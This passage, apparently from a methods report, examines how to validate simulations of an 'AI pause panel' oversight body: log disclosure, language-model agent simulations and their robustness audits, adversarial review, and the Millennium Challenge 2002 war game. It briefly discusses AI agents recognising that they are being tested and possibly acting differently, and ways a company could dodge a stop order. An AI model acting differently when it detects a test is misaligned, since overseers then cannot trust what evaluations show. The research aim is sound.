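- the person responsible, the checks made and the reasons for any later changes.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting limit for producing the file in some workflows, adjusted to the risk. He treats a failure to produce it as a weakness to fix and then retest with another drill, not as proof of wrongdoing. The proposal is plausible, but his only case is hypothetical, so it is not yet clear how often drills would find problems that ordinary audits miss.

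The same exercise would suit simulation studies. After the runs, an outsider could pick one decision, such as member 4's change of vote, and ask the organisers to reconstruct it from the records. The outsider could do this for every run in a study of nine rehearsals, but would need to take a random sample from thousands of software runs. If one run in ten has a serious gap in its records, checking one run gives a 10% chance of finding a gap, and checking 22 gives about a 90% chance.

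A drill at a real AI company would also help validate the simulation by showing how long the company takes to reconstruct an incident.

### When the logs have to stay private

A realistic log can be dangerous to publish. It may describe a weakness in a real company's network, or reveal scenarios that the organisers want to use again. Players may also speak less freely if they expect the log to be published.

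*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list each safety claim, state which system they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure. Those who disclosed less would be allowed to claim less. The proposal concerns claims about AI models, but it can be adapted to the pause panel.

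| Level of disclosure | Who can check the evidence | What it can support | Possible claim about the pause panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific claim | The panel met its deadline in eight of nine runs, as the logs show |
| Controlled | Reviewers bound by confidentiality | A strong but qualified claim | Reviewers confirmed eight of nine, with stated caveats |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only | The organisers report having held nine private runs |

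At the controlled level, five to seven reviewers would examine the material in a secure environment and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. In an invented example, a paper claims that a model falls below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret test questions. The reviewers accept the claim within its stated scope but add three caveats. One is that the automated judge disagreed with human judges about 8% of the time, and the paper's result did not account for this error.

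Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified for such reviews and that some have ties to the companies concerned. They would exclude reviewers who had recently worked with or taken money from the authors' organisation. They expect each paper to take reviewers 40 to 60 hours in total, and would begin with at most five papers per conference. Nine full rehearsals of the pause panel would produce several weeks of events, so reviewers would have to search for unscripted interventions and sample the rest.

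Private logs can support a public claim under this arrangement, but the public receives the reviewers' testimony instead of the logs. The value of that testimony depends on whether the reviewers saw everything. The organisers should therefore publish the list of run numbers and file digests before the review begins, so that they can't show the reviewers a favourable selection. Readers also need to know who the reviewers were and what they checked. The proposal is weaker here because reviewers would sign by role instead of by name, so outsiders would find it hard to judge their independence. If nobody independent has seen the logs, the public has only the organisers' word. That may justify commissioning a review, but a minister should not rely on it.

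Often only part of a log is sensitive, and redacting individual entries then keeps much more of the evidence public than withholding the whole log. *OptionWorld* publishes redacted files with digests of both the original and redacted versions, so anyone later given access to an original can confirm that it is the right one. In the extract above, the organisers could black out the company's report and the account records and still publish the times, senders, votes and script column. Readers would see that an unscripted message preceded the decisive request, but they couldn't judge how hard the active account was to find.

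## Simulations that use language models in place of people

A simulation is easiest to record in full when every participant is a program. Language-model agents leave a written record of each message and vote, and their transcripts often read like the minutes of a real meeting. But no person took part, so researchers need separate evidence that people would have acted the same way.

### How a run works

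Li and Tao give a general definition of such simulations, which fits the pause panel well. Besides a role, the designers give each agent a memory and a list of permitted actions. A panel member, for example, can send messages, request records and vote. The designers also decide what each agent knows at the start. The program then repeats five steps until the panel votes or the deadline passes:

1. It works out what each agent can see. The members see the company's report, but the company's lawyer doesn't see the members' private messages.
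2. It selects the agents that may act in this round.
3. It sends each of them a prompt containing its role, its memory and any new information, and the language model replies with an action.
4. It updates each agent's memory.
5. It applies the rules to the actions. If a fourth member has voted to stop, the simulated training stops.

The same prompt can produce different replies, so researchers repeat the run many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

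Li and Tao say that designers often leave much of this implicit in the prompts. If every member's prompt contains the whole company report, every member has in effect read it, although a real member might never open the annex. Free conversation also makes the fifth step harder, because an agent that writes "I would probably stop, unless the company objects" has not clearly voted. Li and Tao recommend putting the rules on visibility, timing and consequences in separate files that outsiders can inspect.

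### Why designers of procedures use them

Language-model simulations are cheap to run. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of its simulated AI market, which covers 40 months, takes about an hour and costs about $1 to $2. Because no real person can lose a job and no real secret can leak, researchers can make a simulated incident as severe as they like. They can also change one rule and keep everything else the same.

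Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, used this last advantage to compare trading rules. Four artificial buyers and four artificial sellers could each trade one unit per period. Only the rules of exchange varied, while the value of the goods to each buyer, their cost to each seller and the instructions about earnings stayed the same. In a call market, all the agents submitted sealed offers and the program matched them. In posted markets, one side named prices and the other accepted or passed. In a continuous auction, agents arrived one at a time and accepted an offer or posted their own. In bilateral bargaining, random pairs made one proposal each. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains from trade that the agents achieved, averaged over ten markets of five periods each.

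| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The rules made a large difference, which is encouraging for comparing procedures, but their ranking depended on the model. The continuous auction ranked best with Claude Sonnet and worst with Gemini. A committee that compared two voting rules using a single model could easily choose the wrong rule. The experiment included no human traders, so it doesn't show which model behaves most like people.

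Rules that nobody meant to study can matter just as much. The pause panel's rules don't specify who speaks first, but a simulation has to use some speaking order, which may affect the vote.

### When the wording changes the result

A robustness audit reruns a simulation with different design choices to see whether the conclusion holds. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such choices matter in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns five and the other player nothing.

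Two copies of a model played a ten-round game 30 times for each version of the prompt. Every version described the same strategic personality, but one used a plain paragraph and another a descriptive list. Agents based on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% of the time with the list. The same change in format changed the cooperation rate by 78 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only one in DeepSeek V3.2.

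Researchers would not have predicted these figures from tests of single agents. Switching from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents with fixed strategies, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. Switching from paragraph to table changed it by 59 points against fixed opponents and one point between copies. Researchers therefore have to audit the whole simulation as well as its parts.

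In a second test, 100 agents posted and replied on an invented social network. When the researchers rewrote the agents' personalities from bullet points into prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of paired cases, but the same target in only 55.1%. After a similar rewording, members of a simulated pause panel might ask as many questions as before but put them to different people.

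The audits' findings are not entirely stable. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) earlier found that a longer feed of posts strengthened the clustering of like-minded GPT-5.2 agents, while the agents' level of activity made no significant difference. In the later paper, activity mattered and feed length did not. The papers use different statistical tests and may differ in their settings, so neither is necessarily wrong. Both report a large effect of personality format, but the same team produced both papers using the same test games, so this is not an independent replication.

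### Comparisons with people

Most of the favourable comparisons between language models and people concern surveys. Li and Tao report that defenders of the method point to models that reproduced survey answers and voting preferences when given a demographic profile. Kim and Boggust cite a 2024 study that built agents from long interviews and scored them on how well they reproduced the interviewees' survey responses. Neither comparison involves a group that has to reach a decision before a deadline.

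A less favourable comparison comes from customer service. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) summarises a study in which Seshadri and colleagues had AI agents handle retail tasks for real customers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and for customers played by language models. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. The mismatch was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

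An error of nine points might not matter to someone looking for broad weaknesses in a procedure, but it could easily reverse a close comparison between two versions. The extra politeness is a particular concern for the pause panel, because a simulated company may be more forthcoming than a real one with lawyers present. Asking several judges to rate the transcripts would not solve this because, as Caban points out, judges can agree perfectly about a distorted interaction.

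### Six ways a simulated society can mislead

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) sets out six conditions, abbreviated in its title, for using language-model societies as evidence about people. The paper checks 576 studies from 350 papers against these conditions. The table includes results for the 22 studies of group deliberation and collective choice, the category closest to the pause panel. The percentages exclude studies that gave too little information to judge.

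| Principle | What it requires | All studies that met it | Group deliberation | A breach in a pause-panel study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | 85% | 91% | Seven identical members |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what others actually do | 93% | 81% | Members see only "five colleagues favour stopping" |
| Memory | Agents keep and revise what they have learned | 84% | 80% | A member forgets the company's correction |
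| Minimal control | Prompts don't dictate the behaviour under study | 47% | 53% | "You are anxious about AI and err on the side of stopping" |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 38% | 71% | The agents recognise a test of AI oversight |
| Realism | Claims of human likeness rest on data about people | 36% | 48% | The only check is against a theoretical voting model |

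Only 14 studies met all six conditions, and 91% clearly broke at least one.

Breaching Profile would be especially harmful to the pause panel. An earlier calculation showed that seven members who always vote alike are no more reliable than one. Seven copies of one model may almost always vote alike, even if they have different names.

Profile and Minimal control can seem to conflict, since any personality in a prompt steers the agent. Under *The PIMMUR Principles*, whether a personality is acceptable depends on the research question. Giving most agents selfish personalities is a fault in a general study of cooperation, but not in a study of how selfish people cooperate. By the same reasoning, researchers may write a cautious member into the panel to study how caution affects the discussion, but they can't then report that panels tend to be cautious.

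To test Unawareness, the researchers gave six recent models the instructions from the studies and asked them to infer the purpose. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. In a pilot with older models and 39 papers, the rate was 50.8%, and the researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. But the pilot covered a different set of papers, which may explain part of the increase. A model that can infer the purpose when asked also may not do so unprompted during a simulation. Recognition is therefore a warning sign, but researchers still have to test whether it changed the models' behaviour.

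The strongest evidence that these conditions matter comes from repeating five experiments with the principles enforced. The effects originally reported often vanished or reversed, including the gradual decay of a message passed from agent to agent.

### Matching behaviour and matching reasons

A simulation could meet all six conditions and reproduce every vote of a real panel while its agents gave the wrong reasons for those votes. It would then lack what Kim and Boggust call representational adequacy. A simulation is representationally adequate for a given claim if its agents' stated reasons match those that members of the real population would give in the same situation.

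Besides their example of the missed health calls, they describe two other ways in which behaviour can hide reasons. A person may consider acting and decide against it, which leaves no trace in the record. A total may also stay constant while the people it counts, or their motives, change. Both could occur on the pause panel. A member who says nothing may have no doubts, or may be afraid to contradict the chair. If the panel votes 3 to 4 at both meetings, different members may have voted to stop each time.

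To check the agent's reasons, researchers need to record the situation, the agent's reasoning and its action together, then compare that record with accounts from suitable people. For the panel, these could be members of drug-trial committees or former emergency managers. Their accounts are imperfect too, because people only partly understand their own motives and prefer to give respectable ones.

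A language model's stated reasoning may also have little to do with what produced its answer. Researchers can test this by editing a stated reason and checking whether the action changes. If an agent votes to stop "because an account is still active", and votes the same way after the researchers delete that reason, the reason probably didn't affect the vote. Kim and Boggust offer no finished way to measure representational adequacy, which they regard as an open problem.

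### A simulated market for AI evaluation

Dave and colleagues explain in unusual detail what their simulation can support. The simulation contains six companies that develop AI models, an organisation that runs benchmarks, a regulator, four kinds of funder, the news media and 51 groups of consumers. Language models make the monthly decisions of the companies, funders and regulator, and each model represents an institution rather than a person. The consumers and the media follow fixed rules.

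The study tests what happens when the benchmark organisation keeps its test questions and their weighting private, so that companies cannot tailor their models to them. The main measure is the gap between a model's published score and how well the model serves the users whose needs the benchmark most closely matches. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three, and on those three it widened in all ten pairs of runs. One of the three tested clinical reasoning. Its private version gave more weight to general reasoning, at which the companies were already strong, and less to medical knowledge, so scores rose although the models served users no better.

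The researchers arrange their evidence under four activities defined by the simulation specialist Robert Sargent.

| Activity | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data validity | Are the inputs sound? | Five inputs draw on outside data, including the incident rate; others are stated modelling choices |
| Conceptual validation | Does the design contain the right things? | Incentives follow documented ones; the simulation reproduces five broad patterns, three of them by design |
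| Verification | Does the program follow the design? | Hidden facts cannot reach an agent's prompt; the program saves each agent's reasoning |
| Operational validation | Are the results accurate enough for their use? | Comparisons with rule-based agents, other language models and a statistical model, but not with a real market |

The most informative comparison is with rule-based agents, simple programs that cannot read the labels "public" and "private". They produced the same direction of change on 12 of the 13 benchmarks, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one language model. But this also means the language models added little to the main finding. In the rule-based runs, 93 to 96% of the change came directly from the scoring formula, and those runs cost about a thousandth as much as the runs with language models. Language models may matter more for other questions. In a small test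 of whether benchmark organisations should charge companies for submissions, market concentration rose with rule-based agents and fell with language models. The paper treats neither result as established.

One of their checks shows that a single convincing transcript can leave a reader with a plausible but unsupported account of how AI companies respond to competition. They inserted news that a rival had released a powerful model at a tenth of the usual training cost. In the first run, the companies' agents discussed the threat sensibly, and four of five competitors raised the share of their budget spent on research. In three repeat runs, the agents again discussed the news, but some companies raised research spending and others cut it.

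Dave and colleagues also audited their design against the six PIMMUR principles. They found support for each, such as distinct company profiles, separate memories and prompts that never mention "gaming" a benchmark. The audit is weaker on Unawareness and Realism. For Unawareness, they argue from the wording of the prompts that agents would not recognise the experiment, but they report no test in which models tried to guess its purpose. For Realism, they point to features modelled on real institutions, but concede that they set the consumers' behaviour by hand.

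The paper ranks its evidence low in a hierarchy topped by the successful prediction of new real-world data. It expects the simulation to get the direction and order of effects right, but not their size, and states that the simulation "predicts no real market". On NASA's scale this would probably earn a 1 for validation, which is enough for a study meant to generate hypotheses. The simulation would not support conclusions about whether companies obey a regulator, because the simulated regulator's audits are only advisory and the companies' prompts contain no section on its interventions.

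### A robustness audit for the pause panel

Suppose a language-model study finds that the pause panel is more likely to stop an ongoing incident if members vote by secret ballot rather than aloud in turn. Ye and colleagues give a five-step procedure for auditing such a claim. Researchers state the claim, list the design choices that might affect it, fix the tests and the pass criterion in advance, report the results, and limit the claim to what those results support.

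The second step is to judge whether each choice corresponds to something real that could affect the outcome. If the result depends on a choice that does, such as whether the company's report is accurate, the researchers have learned where the claim applies. If it depends on a choice that exists only in the simulation, such as whether a member's biography is a paragraph or a list, the result is an artefact.

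Because no team can test every choice, Ye and colleagues advise starting with those closest to the claimed mechanism, trying a meaningful range of alternatives and using several model families. They also want the audit to be stricter for claims that inform policy than for exploratory ones. A secret ballot presumably works by reducing social pressure, so before testing the wording of the contractor's address, this audit should vary the members' personalities, how the discussion appears in their memories, who speaks first and which model plays them.

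In the invented results below, the researchers ran each ballot 400 times under each condition. They decided beforehand that the claim would survive a test only if the whole 95% interval for the secret ballot's advantage lay above five percentage points, and would fail if the whole interval lay below five.

| Change from the original | Real counterpart? | Stopped, open vote | Stopped, secret ballot | Advantage (95% interval) | Result |
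|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52% | 70% | 18 (11 to 25) | Survives |
| Biographies as lists | No | 24% | 41% | 17 (11 to 23) | Survives |
| Discussion summarised in memory | No | 50% | 60% | 10 (3 to 17) | Unclear |
| Misleading company report | Yes | 33% | 30% | −3 (−9 to 3) | Fails |
| Different model family | No | 66% | 63% | −3 (−10 to 4) | Fails |

The result in the last row is reason enough to withdraw the conclusion. The real panel contains no language model, so whether secret ballots help should not depend on which model the simulation uses. Ye and colleagues would class the claim as implementation-sensitive. The researchers could still report what happened with the first model, but they could not recommend a secret ballot based on that result.

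If the second model had agreed with the first, the claim would have been scope-limited because it failed when the company's report was misleading. The researchers could then say that, in the simulation, secret ballots help when the report is accurate. But the verdict would be inconclusive until they settled the unclear row, which would take roughly 800 runs of each ballot if the advantage stayed near ten points. The claim would count as robust only if it passed under every tested condition and the tests covered the choices that matter.

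The list format more than halved the open vote's success rate but hardly changed the secret ballot's advantage. The comparison between the two voting methods therefore passed that test, but a claim that the panel stops 70% of ongoing incidents would fail the audit.

Passing an audit doesn't show that a result holds for people. Different models are trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same errors in simulating how committees behave. Ye and colleagues likewise say that similarity to human behaviour must be validated separately.

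### The case for using them anyway

Defenders reply that every method is sensitive to its details. Survey results depend on how questions are worded, and laboratory results depend on who volunteers. Ye and colleagues agree but answer that those fields have developed routine checks, and that language-model simulations need their own. This seems right, and it is a reason to audit the simulations more rather than abandon the method.

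A second defence is that much useful work doesn't require agents to resemble people closely. Suppose the agent playing the company's lawyer discovers the loophole mentioned earlier, that a challenge to four members' independence can keep them away. Anyone can confirm the loophole by reading the rules, whether or not a human lawyer would have thought of it. The simulation has served as an easy way to search for loopholes, and its result doesn't depend on the agent's realism. But if the agents find no loopholes, that doesn't show that none exist, since the failure may reflect only the agents' habits.

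Similarity to humans matters least where the real participants would be AI systems. A company might use an agent to draft its incident report, and the panel might use another to search the records. Designers can then put the same systems in the simulation, which meets much of Roush's condition that an experiment's sample be of the same kind as its target. *The PIMMUR Principles* concerns claims about human society and does not cover studies of AI societies for their own sake. Chupilkin argues that organisations that deploy agents must choose the models and also design the rules for how the agents interact, and his market is a small test of such rules.

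The audit would also have a different meaning if an AI system were actually going to draft the report. The choice of model would then be part of the procedure being tested, and a result that held for only one model would be useful to a company that used that model. The researchers would still have to match the company's model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. They would also have to repeat the study whenever the company changed the model.

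## External adversarial review and published dissents

The researchers who run a robustness audit also choose its tests, usually from the weaknesses they already suspect. In an external adversarial review, people independent of the authors try to make the procedure fail or show that the study's conclusion is wrong. If they or the players still disagree with the authors, a published dissent lets readers see why.

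### What reviewers can attack

Reviewers of a pause-panel study have three possible targets: the procedure, the simulation and the inference that the authors draw from it.

Reviewers attack the procedure by looking for ways around the rules as written. One reviewer might play a company that moves its training run to a subsidiary the stop order doesn't name. If the rules allow this, the drafters have a flaw to fix, even if the rest of the simulation was unrealistic.

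Reviewers attack the simulation by looking for a difference from the real world that could change the result. For example, a former AI company manager might notice that the simulated company never asks its parent company for approval. If adding that step raises the reporting time from 20 hours to 31, the company misses the 24-hour deadline it met in the original simulation.

A reviewer can accept the results of every simulation run and still reject the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose nine panels of volunteers all vote on time, and the researchers conclude that real panels would too. A reviewer could reply that every volunteer had cleared three days for the exercise, which real members could not do.

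A study should state which targets its reviewers attacked. "Reviewers found no serious problems" could mean that they searched the rules for loopholes but did not read any of the logs.

AI developers already commission red teaming, a kind of adversarial review in which people look for failures by thinking or acting as an opponent would. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, but that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models and tends to neglect the people, organisations and software around them. A pause-panel review would have the same fault if reviewers tried to trick the software that summarises incident reports but never asked how a company might delay a report.

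Majumdar and colleagues also warn that red teaming is only for show unless somebody tracks each problem, fixes it and checks that the fix causes no new ones. They want red teaming to start when a project is conceived. This is good advice for the panel, because reviewers who arrive after nine rehearsals can no longer change the scenarios. But reviewers who helped design a study may be reluctant to criticise it later. The organisers could ask one group to criticise the design before the first run, publish its comments, and have a second group review the results.

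### Independence and powers

Journal peer reviewers are usually independent of the authors, but they mostly work from the manuscript. They rarely add scenarios or require new simulation runs, and many journals keep the reviews private. A devil's advocate, appointed by the authors to argue against them, may know the study much better but still answers to them.

An advocate's objection is also weaker evidence that a study is unsound than an objection from a reviewer who was free to agree. As an invented example, suppose half of all studies are unsound, and free reviewers object to 60% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones. An objection from a free reviewer then raises the probability that a study is unsound from 50% to 86%. An objection from an advocate, whose job is to object to every study, leaves it at 50%. The advocate's arguments may still be excellent, but readers have to check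 them, because the objection alone is no evidence.

Institutions have tried to make disagreement routine. Majumdar and colleagues describe the popular story of Israel's "tenth man", who must disagree whenever everyone else agrees. The story is partly fiction, but after the Yom Kippur War of 1973 Israeli intelligence did set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. Such a unit can ensure that somebody states the opposing case even when nobody else is willing to, but it doesn't replace reviewers who have reached their own conclusions.

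Reviewers' independence depends on who pays them, who appoints them and who can stop them from publishing. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes rules on all three for red teams that test the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy. An independent board committee commissions the team, and the executives who own the strategy can't narrow its scope. Management may correct factual errors but may not delete, soften or rewrite findings, and its response appears separately. The team must have no continuing commercial interest in the strategy and no role in carrying it out. The team may report any refusal of access to a document as a finding.

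The last rule is especially useful because a reviewer who never saw the log of run 6 can still report that the organisers withheld it, even without being able to say what was wrong with it. Janssen, who published the scheme from his own firm, Apparens, describes it as a design that nobody has yet tested in practice. The rules are sensible, but no evidence yet shows that teams working under them find more faults.

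For the pause panel, a university or a research funder could appoint the reviewers and pay them a fixed fee in advance. They would also need three powers:

- **Their own scenarios.** The authors should not see these before the runs. If the budget allows nine rehearsals, the organisers could reserve two for the reviewers.
- **Complete logs.** These should include abandoned runs and everything the organisers told the players.
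- **Reruns.** Reviewers of a software study can do these themselves. Reviewers of a rehearsal usually can't, so they need the right to ask for one and to report a refusal.

Reviewers with these powers should pass a smaller share of unsound procedures, which makes a pass stronger evidence that a procedure is sound. Without these powers, they may still catch errors in the write-up.

NASA's standard makes technical review optional, but a team that holds a review must record the results and report the findings to decision-makers. A team that avoids review has no findings to report, though it must still disclose its low grade for technical review. The standard recommends, but does not require, that reports include dissenting technical opinions about the credibility of the results. Even if a team leaves out a dissent, it must warn decision-makers about any unfixed defect or failed acceptance criterion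 the dissenter identifies.

### Letting affected people contest the simulation

Technical reviewers may share the authors' blind spots about how other people live and work. Luo and colleagues address this problem in three preconditions for using large simulations with language-model agents in policy.

1. **Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.** The historical records used to check such a simulation may themselves reflect discrimination. Before it plays a significant role, its builders should compare it with what the groups report about their own lives, collect calibration data with their participation, and disclose the differences within each group that it can't represent. Otherwise they should leave those groups out and say so prominently.
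2. **Builders should not simulate people without their participation.** The people concerned should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. They should later receive the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation.
3. **Nobody should simulate without accountability.** Otherwise the developer, the commissioner and the policymaker can each blame the others for any harm. The measures described earlier serve this purpose: a named party for each choice, validation that the commissioner does not control, and a formal way to contest the simulation.

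The rule on validation applies to the pause panel. A ministry that has already announced the panel would like the study to succeed, and a company that might have to obey the panel would like the study to fail, so neither should choose the people who judge whether the simulated company behaves like a real one.

The preconditions on participation need some adapting because the panel's designers are simulating an institution rather than a population. The most obvious people to consult are engineers who would have to report their own employer's incident. They could say whether staff would "recognise" an incident in writing, or would phone a manager and wait.

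Luo and colleagues would treat any difference between a model's output and a community's account as a failure of the model. That seems too strict, since people can misremember what they did or describe it too favourably. If engineers say they would report within six hours and the simulation gives 20 hours, the organisers should investigate both figures.

Once a simulation enters the policy record, officials may treat its provisional results as an established baseline. An objection is much less useful if it enters the record years after the results.

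### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military's Joint Forces Command held a war game called Millennium Challenge 2002 in July and August of that year. It had more than 13,500 participants, combined computer simulation with live training, and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains and publishes government records. The game was set in 2007 and tested "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly. One supporting idea was effects-based operations, which combine force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure.

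Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing Red force in Millennium Challenge 2002, playing a rogue general in a Gulf country. His signed dissent, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), describes the exercise from Red's side.

The American side, called Blue, issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper had twice tried and failed to open talks. On 26 July he rehearsed an attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. As more amphibious ships entered the Gulf the next morning, he decided to strike first. He had used couriers for sensitive messages and lights to signal to aircraft, so Blue had few radio messages to intercept. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft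 overwhelmed Blue's defences and sank 19 ships, including the carrier, within ten minutes.

The organisers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the losses as much heavier. After learning that a modelling fault had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, the officer removed all those hits from the assessment, which saved only one more ship.

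The organisers restricted Red before the attack and added further restrictions after it. The table lists their reasons, as Van Riper reported them, and his rating of how much each restriction would affect the assessment of the concepts.

| Restriction on Red | Organisers' reason | Effect, in Van Riper's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks during a 17-day gap before play began | Blue could not adjust its orders in the gap | Moderate |
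| No major attacks at night, except in response to Blue | Too few staff for play around the clock | Significant |
| Organisers direct Red's forces from 29 July, bypassing Van Riper | Blue was not ready to land, and live events had to go ahead | Very significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the Red general; later, too secret for this exercise | Significant |
| Red troops surrender on two of four islands | Blue lacked the forces to take all four | Moderate alone, very significant with other scripting |

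The night rules changed twice in the first days of play. For a time, Blue could start combat at night and Red could not. Jones mentions the ban on Red without saying it applied only at night, which makes it sound broader than it was.

Messages quoted in the dissent show how the direct control worked. On 29 July the organisers told Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and strike them. If the strikes failed, the organisers would turn off the remaining defences. Blue also could not find the Red commander, so from 5 August the organisers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

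Van Riper concluded that the organisers had scripted the exercise to give Blue a quick victory. He thought they could present it only as training that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures, and that any stronger claim was "not credible".

### The organisers' defence

General Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, answered these criticisms at a Pentagon press briefing on 17 September 2002 (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*). He said that Van Riper had judged Millennium Challenge as an exercise, when it was mainly an experiment on new concepts, and that Van Riper did not know about all the practical limits on it. For example, the transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemical weapons, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the troops taking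 part could do neither.

Kernan agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but blamed two flaws in the simulation. The live ships had to stay in permitted training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their virtual counterparts to the same positions, although the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off part of the ships' simulated self-defence because it was firing at commercial traffic.

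If Kernan was right about these flaws, the sinking is poor evidence that a real fleet would have been lost. The naval officer's reassessment does not settle the question, because the officer corrected a different fault and left the ships close to shore. Organisers can also have good reasons to restore a fleet. Micah Zenko, an expert on war games, told Jones that the live training could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet.

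But neither flaw makes the later victory good evidence for the concepts. Kernan insisted that the organisers "did not preconceive anything", which is hard to reconcile with the messages about air defences or with his own statement that they forced Blue to carry out a raid. His explanation of the raid, that the organisers cared more about how quickly Blue could plan it than about whether it succeeded, is more persuasive.

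A scripted enemy does little to weaken a claim of that kind. Kernan reported, for example, that Blue's commander kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. That result holds however Red behaved, provided Red had no means of jamming the link. But an exercise can support the claim that the concepts defeat a capable enemy only if the enemy is free to win. Kernan did not present the exercise as a complete success. He judged two of the four main concepts not ready to go forward. One of them was effects-based operations, which he still expected to become the future way of fighting.

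The organisers' plan may have made a negative result hard to report. It defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept and did not mention rejection.

The organisers could have kept the live training on schedule and still protected the evidence. They could have recorded the first attack as a Red victory, with the modelling faults stated beside it, then restored the fleet and labelled all later results as conditional on the fleet's survival. In a simulation separate from the live forces, they could also have moved the ships out to sea, repaired the self-defence model and let Van Riper attack again.

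Organisers of a pause-panel rehearsal could face the same choice. If the company's lawyers suspend four members in hour 2 and the organisers reinstate them to avoid wasting the other players' three days, the run can still provide evidence on how the panel weighs a misleading report. But it should count as a failure in any total of how often the panel stops training.

### Twenty-two years to publish a dissent

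The public learned of the dispute almost immediately. According to Jones, a 2002 *Army Times* article quoted Van Riper's charge that the exercise was "rigged" and mentioned his report. When a reporter at the September briefing asked Kernan to release the report, Kernan said he first had to brief the defence secretary but expected much of it to become public eventually.

The organisers' side was able to publish its account before Van Riper's dissent became public. Myers (2002), an analyst at U.S. Joint Forces Command, wrote about the exercise in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, an article in the winter issue of a military journal. The command's 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* became public in 2012, according to Jones. It describes the exercise as a "major milestone" and the most extensive and realistic assessment of the concepts to date and, as Jones points out, rates the loss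 of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Jones requested Van Riper's dissent in 2013, and the Defense Department released a redacted version in 2024, after five government bodies had reviewed it.

For about 12 years, the public could read the official report but not Van Riper's dissent. He told Jones that officials could have released it with the same redactions the day after he wrote it.

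The command had also restricted Red in an exercise the year before. According to the magazine War on the Rocks, the organisers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where the missiles were. The organisers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. A dissent attached to that report would have let its readers question the assumption.

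Joint Forces Command chose Van Riper itself, and Kernan said he had brought Van Riper in because he was controversial. The organisers gave their chosen critic the means to attack their plan, at least at first. But they kept control over what the public could read, which made their openness much less valuable to outsiders.

### Who may dissent, and how authors answer

Any player, facilitator, author or reviewer should be able to write a dissent, because each sees something that others miss. The organisers should show all of them the draft conclusions and then invite dissents. If nobody dissents, the organisers should state in the study how many people had the chance.

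A useful dissent identifies the claim it disputes and cites the evidence, preferably by log entry. It explains how much the problem changes the conclusion, what the dissenter accepts, what they could not observe, and what evidence would change their mind. It also declares their interests. Two pages are usually enough, with any supporting analysis in an appendix.

Van Riper does most of this in his report. He rates the effect of each restriction separately and calls several minor. He says he could not observe the technical systems under test. He offers three explanations for why the organisers scripted the surrender on the islands, including that they had made Red too strong from the start. A reader who distrusts his overall conclusion can still use these separate judgements.

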